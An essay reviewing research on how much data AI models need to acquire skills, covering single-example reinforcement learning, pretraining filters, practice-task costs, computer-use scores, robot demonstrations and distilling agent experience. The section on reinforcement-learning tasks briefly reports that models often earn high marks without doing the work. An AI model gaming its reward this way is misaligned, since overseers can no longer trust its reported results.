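Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics, on just one problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. The table gives its scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

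| What the model received | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% |
| The sail problem and a solution in its input | 59.0% |
| Training on the sail problem, with a reward for any answer in the right format | 65.4% |
| Training on the sail problem, with a reward for the right answer | 72.8% |
| Training on 1,209 problems | 73.6% |

A different single problem, from geometry, reached 73.6%, the same as the whole set.

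The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. Before training, the model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root. 58% of its attempts ended with 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key had 12.8.

Much of the gain came from learning to end responses properly. Only 60% of the untrained model's responses put a final answer in the box that the marking program checks, and up to about 40% ended in repetition. Rewarding format alone produced 29 of the 37 points the model gained from the sail problem. In another run, Wang and colleagues marked the problem against a wrong answer that the model never produced, so the model earned no reward. Its score still rose to 64.4%, because the training method also encourages varied output regardless of reward.

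If one example mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, the gain should depend heavily on the model, and it did. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem, and did no better with all 1,209 problems. A general-purpose Qwen model rose from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem, and the full set raised it further, to 57.2%.

"One example" also means one problem, however many times the model attempted it. The model made 1,024 attempts in every training step and was still improving at step 1,540, after about 1.6 million attempts.

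*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result to other subjects. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved models' results in physics, chemistry and biology, and a problem written to combine several subjects worked even better. The mathematics problem contained no chemistry, so any chemistry the model used must have come from earlier training. But the model could have learned a general habit from the problem, such as checking each step, and applied it to what it already knew.

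### What changes inside the answers

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the places where reinforcement learning changes a model's answers. They compared a small, pretrained-only Qwen model with a version that had also been trained on mathematics problems. On 120 AIME problems, the original was right in 10.0% of its attempts and the version with the extra training in 19.3%.

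Zhang and colleagues then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

The original model may have had less than nine-tenths of the skill. A weak chess player who takes a master's advice on one move in 25 will also win more games, without having known which moves to play. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the original model's own first choice at those positions, after the same opening word, its score reached only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% with the trained model's choices. The trained model's choices at that 4% of positions therefore contained some knowledge, even if only of when to check a result or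 change course.

Repeated attempts test more directly what the original model could solve. Given 16 tries at each problem, the original model solved 30% of them at least once, and the trained model solved 40%. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which pretrained models caught up with their trained versions when both had a great many tries. If the same happened here, much of the gain would be elicitation under Li and Liu's definition, at least for someone who could make that many attempts and recognize a correct answer.

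### Taking something out of pretraining

All of these studies start with a finished model and try to infer what it had already learned. Researchers can get a firmer answer by deciding before training what to leave out of the model's data.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) pretrained a model of GPT-2's size (124 million parameters) on web text from which they had removed digits and mathematical symbols. They then trained it on 10,000 short sums such as "4+9-8+8=13". They left out zero as a term and as a complete answer, though the symbol did occur at the end of numbers such as 10. They then tested the model on sums like "3-3=0" and "2+6+0=8".

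The model didn't learn to handle zero from these sums, and neither did versions with no pretraining or with unfiltered pretraining. Two models with a billion parameters also failed, although one had been trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The researchers had given them new symbols for the digits so that they couldn't rely on arithmetic from their training data.

The researchers next mixed between 1 and 1,024 sums containing zero into the training set. With 64 of them, the pretrained model got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 more than 90%. A model without pretraining also learned, but more slowly. For each result, the researchers estimated how many examples the unpretrained model would need to match it, and calculated the saving:

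saving = 1 − (examples the pretrained model had / examples the other model would need)

The average saving was 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41.2% to 55.9%. At that rate, the pretrained model learns as much from 64 examples as the other does from about 124. Pretraining therefore made the model about twice as efficient if only new examples are counted. On the full count it was far less efficient, because it had gone through roughly 48 billion tokens of pretraining to save about 60 sums.

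The experiment cleanly separates the contribution of pretraining from that of the examples, but it is less clear what knowledge the filter kept out. The text still contained number words, because the researchers had converted most numerals into words to keep the documents from being deleted. The model could have read about "zero" and "nothing" and learned something about the idea, if not the symbol. That may partly explain why it needed fewer examples.

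Withholding zero also made the test unusually hard. When the researchers varied which digit they withheld, the model did best with digits in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9. They suggest that it can fill a gap between digits it knows more easily than it can extend the range. All the models were small and answered without writing out any steps, so their failures are poor evidence about current models, which have proved new theorems.

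In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld a whole subject from some models' training data for safety. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text, and for others they filtered out text related to hazardous biology. This removed between 5% and 10% of documents, because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about that subject and about as well on everything else.

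The researchers compared these filtered models with ones that had read the hazardous text and then received extra training to suppress what they had learned. Both kinds initially did badly on questions about the hazardous material, much as a model can fail a test because it lacks a skill or because it has it but doesn't use it. With further training, the suppressed knowledge came back quickly, even when the new text had nothing to do with biology. The filtered models didn't learn it from unrelated text, and their scores stayed low even after training on about 300 million tokens of text on the withheld subject.

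This is close to a real version of the two calendar models, except that here m differs enormously. For the suppressed models, m was small because the knowledge was still in the weights. For the filtered models, 300 million tokens wasn't enough, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on m. That limit is about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data, which is far more than a few examples but far less than it takes to train a model from the beginning.

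The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their input, because they had learned from the rest of the corpus how to read a passage and answer questions about it. The tests mainly measured factual knowledge, through questions with short answers, so they don't show how much data it would take to restore a practical skill. Researchers studying the risks from open-weight models need to know that too.

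### Dividing the cost of a shared corpus

The filtering experiment shows why it is so hard to assign each skill a share of pretraining. The models learned to read about biology and everything else from the same general text, so there is no correct way to divide that text among subjects.

Suppose a corpus has 8 trillion tokens of general text, 1 trillion about law and 1 trillion about medicine. Drafting a contract requires the general text and the law, and summarizing a patient's records requires the general text and the medicine. Here are several ways to charge the two skills, in trillions of tokens:

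| Rule | Contracts | Patient records | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each skill for everything it needs | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Charge each skill only for its special text | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Charge contracts first, then whatever records add | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Charge records first, then whatever contracts add | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Charge equal shares | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The token counts from the first two rules don't add up to the 10 trillion in the corpus. Those from the other three do, but their counts for drafting a contract differ by a factor of up to nine. The amortized measure, P/K + m, divides the pretraining data equally among the skills. The Shapley value from game theory gives the same shares by averaging each skill's count over every possible order of the skills, and it is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions. But fairness between skills has no bearing on how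 much data a model will need next.

The effect of removing text from pretraining can be measured. If a developer deletes the legal text and trains the model again, the model will get worse at drafting contracts and need more examples to regain the skill. The useful comparison is between m with the text and m without it. In the zero experiment, which removed all of pretraining, m was 64 with pretraining and about 124 without it.

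These effects don't have to add up either. If court rulings and legal textbooks each contain enough to teach contract drafting, deleting only one will do nothing, but deleting both will do a great deal. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that the effects of their substitutions can overlap, so the percentages aren't separate shares of the gain.

The main obstacle is expense, since every comparison requires another pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models so that other researchers can study the effects of leaving text out of pretraining. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model whose developer keeps the corpus private. When such a model performs a new task after seeing ten examples, they usually can't tell whether the examples taught the skill or brought out one the model had already learned.

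## Where does a new skill still cost a great deal of data?

A model that works out the rules of a game from its input loses them when the session ends, unless its harness saves notes. To make a skill permanent, a developer has to change the weights, which usually takes far more data. The marginal count, m, can therefore be small when the model learns a skill from its input and very large when the same skill is trained into its weights.

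In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel compares how much information a model stores per token in its context and in its weights. Llama 3 70B keeps about 320 kilobytes for every token in its input. Its weights are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 0.075 bits per token. The input figure is about 35 million times larger. This suggests why a detail that appears once in pretraining rarely survives, but the ratio doesn't measure efficiency, because storing a passage isn't the same as learning from it.

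Daniel Kokotajlo had asked how often a fact must appear in the training text before GPT-3 can recall it. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured this for eight much smaller models that they trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. The models chose the right answer for 26% to 33% of the facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and for 79% to 89% of the more common ones. The curve they fitted is

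chance of recall = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

where x is the number of appearances and a higher α means faster learning. The best model had 360 million parameters and an α of 0.12, so the curve gives it a 34% chance after ten appearances and 49% after 100. For very common facts the curve is too low. In all four network designs, the larger version had the higher α, so a frontier model probably needs fewer repetitions than these did.

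Whole tasks vary even more in how many examples they need. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Accuracy jumped after the first 50 examples on some tasks but hardly moved on others until the model had seen many more. On most tasks, it levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

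The model's accuracy before fine-tuning poorly predicted how many examples a task would need. Je and Raffel predicted this better by taking 32 examples the model was unsure about and calculating how each would change the weights. Tasks tend to need less data when these changes point in similar directions, because learning from one example then helps with the others, whereas a task with conflicting changes is closer to a collection of special cases.

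Most of these tasks involved choosing a category or answering a short question. Developers now want models to do work that takes a professional hours to complete, and nobody has published similar curves for such work.

### Hundreds of experts for one skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites as evidence job listings from companies that sell training material to AI developers. The jobs include converting old documents into polished Word files and, for lawyers, writing realistic merger reviews. He asks readers to imagine needing decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to learn to polish a Word file.

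Independent reporting supports his claim that one skill can take hundreds of experts. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports, from internal documents, that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers building financial models to train its AI. They earned $150 an hour, and OpenAI expected each of them to submit one model a week. At that rate, 100 bankers would produce 5,200 models in a year, a century of work for one banker. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* quotes an account of another project, in which hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists for marking answers.

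Mercor, which recruits such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At the bankers' rate, the contractors' share would pay for about 2.7 million hours of work from this one supplier in six months.

These figures show how much data developers buy, which may be much more than a model needs to become competent. The bankers' project covered restructurings, stock market listings and other kinds of deal, which could count as separate skills. Some of the data is for testing models. A company with millions of customers also has good reason to keep buying data for small improvements. The purchases therefore give at best a rough upper limit on m, though that limit is far above what a trainee banker gets.

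Patel's other figure, hundreds to thousands of attempts at each practice task, is also about right. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that each task is used in five training runs, with 64 attempts per run, or 320 attempts in all. Their company builds such tasks, and they were arguing that developers should pay more for them, but their number of attempts isn't especially high. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated 100 to 1,000 attempts for a hard software task, and a reader of that estimate suggested about 10,000.

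### When success is rare

Reinforcement learning usually works by comparing a group of attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model has no difference to learn from.

Even when some attempts succeed, the model may get only one result for a very long attempt. Erdil and colleagues expected attempts to reach about 500,000 tokens, and a mark of "pass" or "fail" doesn't show which decisions along the way mattered. The mark carries at most one bit of information, and much less when failure is nearly certain. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each mark carries an average of 0.011 bits, so it takes nearly 90 attempts to get one bit.

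If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that the first success comes on attempt k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, and the average wait is 1/p attempts. When p is 0.001, the average is 1,000 attempts. But there is still a 37% chance of no success in the first 1,000, and a developer needs about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of at least one.

The table prices each attempt at $7.50, which is what 500,000 tokens cost at the $15 per million that Erdil and colleagues use.

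| Success rate (p) | Average attempts to first success | Average cost | Chance of any success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | $7,500 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 100 | $750 | 47% |
| 0.02 | 50 | $375 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 10 | $75 | 99.9% |

This is only the cost of the first success, and a model usually needs many successes before it can do something reliably.

Developers therefore try not to start at a success rate of 0.001. Barber and Denain's article for Epoch AI draws on interviews with 18 people who build or use practice tasks. Several wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Fine-tuning a model on experts' worked solutions before reinforcement learning can help it get that far. Practice on easier tasks can also prepare it for harder ones. The developer may drop a task once the model succeeds at it about 70% of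 the time.

The interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A developer that spends thousands of dollars on computation for each task can afford that. The interviewees found it much harder to add tasks without lowering their quality, because models often get a high mark without doing the work.

The number of attempts per task is a poor measure of how efficiently a model learns, because developers match tasks to the model's ability. A stronger model gets harder tasks, and may succeed on them only 2% of the time, as a weaker model did on easier ones. The stronger model could make as many attempts as the weaker one while learning much more from them.

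### Do stronger models need fewer attempts?

Better pretraining should reduce the data needed to learn a new skill. If it raises the initial success rate on a task from 0.001 to 0.02, the first success comes 20 times sooner on average. The model may also detect its mistakes more often, or learn a method that works on many tasks.

The public evidence for this is weak. When Wang and colleagues trained models on a single problem, their mathematical Qwen model gained far more than a Llama model did, which shows that the starting model makes a large difference. But the Llama model had started with the higher score and had about twice as many parameters, so the Qwen model probably gained more because of the kind of pretraining it had received, not because it was stronger in general.

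Developers don't publish how many attempts successive models needed to learn the same skill. When a new model does better, outsiders can't separate the effects of its pretraining, its reinforcement learning method and the amount of practice it got. AI companies have a strong incentive to reduce the number of attempts, so they have probably made some progress, but any particular factor by which a forecaster assumes the number falls with each generation is a guess.

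### Practising the same situation again

Many skills are easy to check but hard to practise. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a skill must also be "grindable", meaning a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. This is simple for programming, because a thousand copies of the model can each get an identical copy of a software project with a missing feature, and any difference in their results comes from what they did.

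An agent's purchase on Amazon is just as easy to check, because the right item either arrives or doesn't. But Amazon would notice a thousand agents trying the same purchase and block them. According to Barber and Denain, it has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. Prices and stock also change between attempts, so an attempt might fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

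Developers get around this by copying the websites. A clone costs about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that Deeptune, a company Mercor acquired, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

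Patel calls this work labour-intensive and hard to scale. That is true of good clones, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many clones are too buggy to be useful. But the cost is small for a company like OpenAI. Barber and Denain put its projected 2026 spending on computation for research and development at $19 billion. One clone can also support hundreds of tasks, so a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds only $100 to the price of each.

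### Is computer use still improving slowly?

Patel's main example of a skill that is easy to check but has progressed slowly was computer use. Recent scores make it hard to call the progress slow now. The best models have passed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified, a test of 369 tasks on a real desktop, including work with files and spreadsheets. Developers have moved on to a harder version, OSWorld 2.0.

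| Test | Who or what | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | People | 72.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Best system, August 2026 | 90.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, completed tasks only | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% |

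The human score comes from gentic.news, and the other results on the older test come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). OpenAI reports the scores for its own two models and says Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. Steel.dev lists the Claude scores on OSWorld 2.0 and notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, so those scores aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's.

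Finishing a task without an error that counts remains difficult. Fable 5.1 gets through 77.9% of the work but finishes only 41.7% of the tasks without such an error. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) tests whether agents achieve each of a task's intermediate goals. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

Some reported failures are scoring errors. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures and found that 15.3% had been marked wrongly. Correcting errors at that rate would raise a model's score of 86% by about two points. The genuine failures came more often from poor planning or not checking the result than from clicking in the wrong place.

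The improvement fits Patel's theory, since it came as developers bought large numbers of clones. He had also predicted that computer use would improve quickly once AI could build good clones itself. The same models got better at most other things too, so the scores can't show that practice in clones caused the improvement. But they do show that the lack of a simulator may hold back a skill only until someone builds one.

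For some skills, nobody can build an environment that allows repeated practice. Patel's examples include winning court cases, running an election campaign and building a business. The result can take months or years, and a lawyer can't repeat a trial a thousand times with different opening arguments to find out which one works. People learn these skills from a few unrepeatable experiences, but a learner that needs hundreds of attempts has no obvious way to acquire them directly.

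AI companies are betting that a model won't have to train on campaigns to manage one. If practice on millions of checkable tasks teaches it to make plans, notice errors and learn from what happens, those skills might be enough. Patel considers this an open question. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that models trained on short inputs may perform worse on longer ones, and takes it as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

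Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence for the companies' bet, because Astra had to work out games it hadn't seen. But each game gave clear results within a few hundred actions, whereas a campaign manager may never find out which decision lost the election.

### Learning to drive

Like LeCun, Patel uses the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says that Waymo and Tesla needed at least three to four orders of magnitude more data than the teenager, even if we count all of the teenager's first 16 years. Sixteen years of 16-hour days is about 93,000 hours, so his estimate equals at least 93 million hours of driving, and perhaps ten times as much. That is at least 4.7 million times as long as the 20 hours of lessons.

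Patel doesn't give a source for the companies' figures or explain how he measured them. A fleet of cars can record an enormous amount of uneventful driving that hardly improves the software, so the amount a company has collected is only an upper limit on what it needed, as with the bankers' financial models.

The comparison also involves different levels of skill. A person with 20 hours of practice is still a new driver, while a company that puts thousands of driverless cars on the road has to prepare them for events most drivers never meet. Much of the company's data may go towards those rare events. A fairer test would measure how much data a car needs to drive as well as a new driver, which Patel's figures don't show. The gap in data could still be very large.

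### Fifty demonstrations for a robot

Patel's robotics example is more telling because it separates the machine's limits from the learner's. He says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while a model that draws on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complicated, open-ended work with the same arm. If he is right, the arm is capable of much more than the model can do with it.

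A pretrained robot model may need very few demonstrations to learn a simple task. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, November 2026) compared six vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They fine-tuned the models on simulated tasks with different numbers of demonstrations. The scores below are for a set of ten short tasks that differ in where the objects are.

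| Model | With 25 demonstrations | With 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.0% | 94% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 44.8% | 73.0% |
| π0 | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 27.5% | 60.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.5% | 30.8% |

With the full set of 432 demonstrations, all five models scored between 97% and 99%, but with only 50, one model succeeded three times as often as another. The 50 demonstrations covered all ten tasks, so π0.5 reached 94% with an average of five per task. A person might need only one, but a ratio of five to one is far smaller than the ratios people quote for driving.

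π0 and π0.5 have the same basic design and differ mainly in their pretraining. Physical Intelligence, the company that made them, trained π0.5 on a wider mixture of data from robots and the web, along with descriptions of the steps within a task. The benefit was greatest for tasks that chain several steps together. There, π0.5 succeeded 63.5% of the time after 25 demonstrations, while π0 managed only 49.8% after 100.

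A newer model doesn't always learn faster. NVIDIA reports that each GR00T model is better than the last at tasks it wasn't specially trained for. Yet N1.5 learned from fewer demonstrations than N1.6 and N1.7 on three of the four sets of tasks. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that some language models predicted text less well but gained more from fine-tuning. These results are another reason not to assume that a stronger model needs fewer attempts in reinforcement learning.

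Chand and Villa Floran ran all their tests in simulation, and the tasks within each set had much in common. A robot in a real kitchen has to deal with unfamiliar objects, bad lighting and things that slip, so the study doesn't show whether five demonstrations would be enough there. It also leaves out the demonstrations and web data used in pretraining.

### Two hours of Atari

Some programs learn quickly without any pretraining. EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, and it starts each game with no prior training, so its full count and its marginal count are both two hours. The human novice has a lifetime of experience with objects, goals and other games, so on the full count the program is by far the more efficient learner. This makes it hard to maintain that machine learning must always need thousands of times as much experience as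 people do.

These programs are called model-based because they use real play to learn a model that predicts the effects of each action. They can then try sequences of actions in the model and learn from the results. EfficientZero V2 extends the method to continuous movements, such as those of a simulated robot. Dreamer, another model-based program, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without seeing human examples.

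Patel suggests that language models could one day replace scarce experience with computation, as EfficientZero does. A model would build a simulation of its job, practise in it and store what it learned in its weights. With 50 simulated steps for every real one, two hours of play would become 100 hours of practice.

Atari is unusually well suited to this. The rules never change, most of what matters is on the screen, and many games update the score every few seconds. The program can soon detect a wrong prediction and start the game again. But two hours is longer than people need to become competent at many of these games, and EfficientZero can't use what it learned in one game to play the next.

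Simulating a court case or an election is much harder because it requires predicting what people will do. A language model wouldn't have to learn how trials and campaigns work from scratch, as EfficientZero would, because its training data describes many of them. But its simulated jurors would behave according to the model's own predictions. If those predictions are wrong about what persuades real jurors, more practice will only make the model better at persuading simulated ones.

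## What changes when one trained model is copied?

Hundreds of experts and thousands of practice attempts are a lot for one skill, but a developer needs them only once, because every copy of the model gets the skill. Pretraining is also done once for all copies. A person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 114,000 years to read 10 trillion words, and could then do one person's job. Copies of a model that has processed that much text can do as many jobs at once as the developer has computers to run them on.

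In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel presents the optimists' argument that what matters to users is how well a model learns within a session, because a company can spread the one-time cost of training over billions of sessions. If training costs $1 billion, it adds $1 to the cost of each session over a billion sessions, or one cent over 100 billion. The company still has to pay to run the model in every session.

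Use can catch up with pretraining very quickly. OpenAI (2026) reported in March that its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Suppose that one of those models had a pretraining corpus of 30 trillion tokens:

1. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the traffic is about 21.6 trillion tokens a day.
2. Dividing 30 trillion by 21.6 trillion gives 1.39 days, so the traffic matches the corpus in about 33 hours.
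3. A year of traffic at that rate is about 7,900 trillion tokens, or roughly 260 for every token of pretraining.

The corpus size is an assumption. The traffic also covers several models, so a single model would take longer to reach its own total. But the figure leaves out ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users. Traffic was also growing fast. Lee and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported 6 billion tokens a minute six months earlier.

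Matching pretraining's computation takes longer than matching its token count, because training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it in use. Training also has to work out how to adjust the weights. If one model handled all this traffic, it would take a little over four days to use as much computation as its pretraining did.

### Train once, deploy many

Copying may also make each additional computer chip more valuable. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI, start from the fact that developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run one copy. They call the computation spent on training T and the computation spent on running the model I, and make two assumptions about how much work the model does:

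- With the same training, twice as many copies do twice as much work.
- More training can replace some of the computation needed to run the model. Multiplying T by 10 lets the developer divide I by 10^c and still get the same output.

A developer can make this trade by training a small model for longer, which makes it cheaper to run. It can also go the other way, and have a less capable model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. The two assumptions together give

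output = constant × I × T^c

Doubling both kinds of computation therefore multiplies output by 2^(1+c). With c at 1, the results are:

| Training computation | Running computation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |

If c were 0.5, the last figure would be about 2.8, still more than double. A human workforce can also more than double its output by doubling its people, but only if the extra people come up with better methods, because it can't pay for one person's extremely expensive education and then copy that person.

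Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which AI makes the chips it runs on. Each time the stock of chips doubles, T doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^c. They acknowledge that this toy model is unrealistic, since its chips never wear out and a million AI workers always produce a million times as much as one. Trading computation between training and running the model also typically works over only a few orders of magnitude. Any product needs some minimum amount of computation, so the extra returns must eventually run out.

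The formula has no term for data. It assumes that more training computation makes the model better at the job, which may be false if nobody has recorded how to do it. The essay gives a good reason why a company can afford an enormous pretraining corpus and a high marginal count, m, but it doesn't show that m is small.

### What reaches the other copies

Every copy of a trained model has the skills stored in its weights, but what one copy learns during a session stays in that session unless someone saves it, shares it or trains it into the weights. For example, if one copy spends a morning working out how a company's billing system behaves, another copy does not have that information.

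Suppose C copies all need the same skill. Each copy can learn it from m examples in its input, while training it into the weights takes a larger number, M. The table assumes C = 1 million, m = 20 and M = 10,000.

| How the copies get the skill | Examples to collect | Examples to process |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy learns by itself | C × m = 20 million | C × m = 20 million |
| All copies read the same saved examples | m = 20 | C × m = 20 million, and again in later sessions |
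| One training run | M = 10,000 | M = 10,000 for each pass through the data |

Training needs 500 times as many examples as one copy does, so it uses less data than separate learning only when there are more than 500 copies (M/m). Sharing saved examples requires the least new data, but the examples take up space in every copy's input.

That space can become large. Patel notes that new employees often take six months or more to become productive, and considers whether a model could keep six months of experience in its input. If the job produced 2,000 tokens an hour, 26 weeks of 40 hours would come to about 2 million tokens. At 320 kilobytes per token, Llama 3 70B would need around 670 gigabytes of memory to hold them, nearly five times as much as for its weights. Each copy with different experience would need its own 670 gigabytes. More recent designs store less per token. A summary would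 also be much shorter than the full record, but it might leave out something the copy needs later.

### Is a good set of notes enough?

Keeping a record in the input helps a great deal when a model works in one setting. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one software project or repairing queries to one database. The model made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn anything from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

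With no learning between tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping a record of earlier attempts in its input raised this to 49.4%, a larger gain than that produced by any method that only changed the weights. Combining the record with reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%. The record saved the model from looking up the same things again, but it also led the model to skip inspecting the current task and checking its work. Reinforcement learning restored some of this inspection and checking.

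According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, however, weight updates beat in-context learning on an adversarial test of following instructions in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). *CLaaS* describes a system that updates an agent's weights while people are using it.

One advantage of notes over weights is that a different model can read them. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory system on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent attempted each task four times and wrote a short rule for later use after every attempt. Its average success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

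The researchers then gave two models each other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral Large's. These results are less impressive than they look because the agents faced the same 97 tasks again, and a note could contain most of the answer. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. They cite earlier research in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did without notes.

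*When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong essay, predicts that better notes and better use of them will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Patel doubts that an agent can acquire new skills this way. He compares the process to teaching saxophone by having each student try the instrument once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner.

Both could be right about different kinds of work. An agent can learn from a note which form a bank requires, and may need nothing more. Playing an instrument takes practice that changes the player. Similarly, the agents in Guo and colleagues' study collected pages of strategy notes on Four in a Row but didn't play reliably better. Nobody has shown which kind of skill makes up more of an ordinary job.

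### Moving experience into the weights

Patel argues that a developer gives up the efficiency of in-context learning as soon as it moves an agent's experience into the weights. An experiment from July 2026 suggests that it can keep much of it. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, used a method they call experience distillation:

1. The model attempts a task several times, with its earlier attempts in its input, and improves as it goes.
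2. The researchers return to each point in the recorded attempts. They give the model what it has learned from the whole record and have it write what it would do next.
3. They train a copy of the model to make the same decisions without seeing that experience.

The method never carries out the decisions from step 2, so it needs no further attempts at the task. Gou and colleagues tested it on 749 software tasks and six text-adventure games. Having the experience in the input improves performance, and the "gain kept" is the share of that improvement that remains after the experience is removed.

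| Method | Software tasks solved | Average game score | Gain kept, software | Gain kept, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 5.3% | 18.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Experience in the input | 76.4% | 45.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Experience distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 | 64.8% | 93.4% |
| Fine-tuning directly on the record | 8.0% | 17.8 | 3.8% | −2.6% |

Fine-tuning on the record itself achieved almost nothing. This fits Patel's remark that people don't get better at a job by memorizing a transcript of every day. The record contains the model's mistakes and dead ends, whereas the decisions in step 2 come from a model that already has access to their outcomes.

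Reinforcement learning used far more attempts and performed worse. On the software tasks, it used 9.6 times as many attempts and solved 17.7%. On the games, it used 57.2 times as many and scored 29.9. Because it never caught up, these ratios probably understate how many more attempts it would need for equal performance, although better-tuned reinforcement learning might have needed fewer.

All these scores are for tasks the model had already practised, which is their main weakness. On 494 new software tasks, distillation raised the success rate from 4.62% to 8.84%, and the gain was about as large in software projects the model hadn't worked on. This is much smaller than the jump from 5.3% to 51.4% on the practised tasks, so most of what the model stored was probably specific to those tasks.

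The method also replaces experience with computation. The recorded experience totaled 61.7 million tokens, and the model wrote up to 172 million more in step 2. When the model wrote only a sixteenth as much, the share of the gain that was retained fell from 64.8% to 31.8%.

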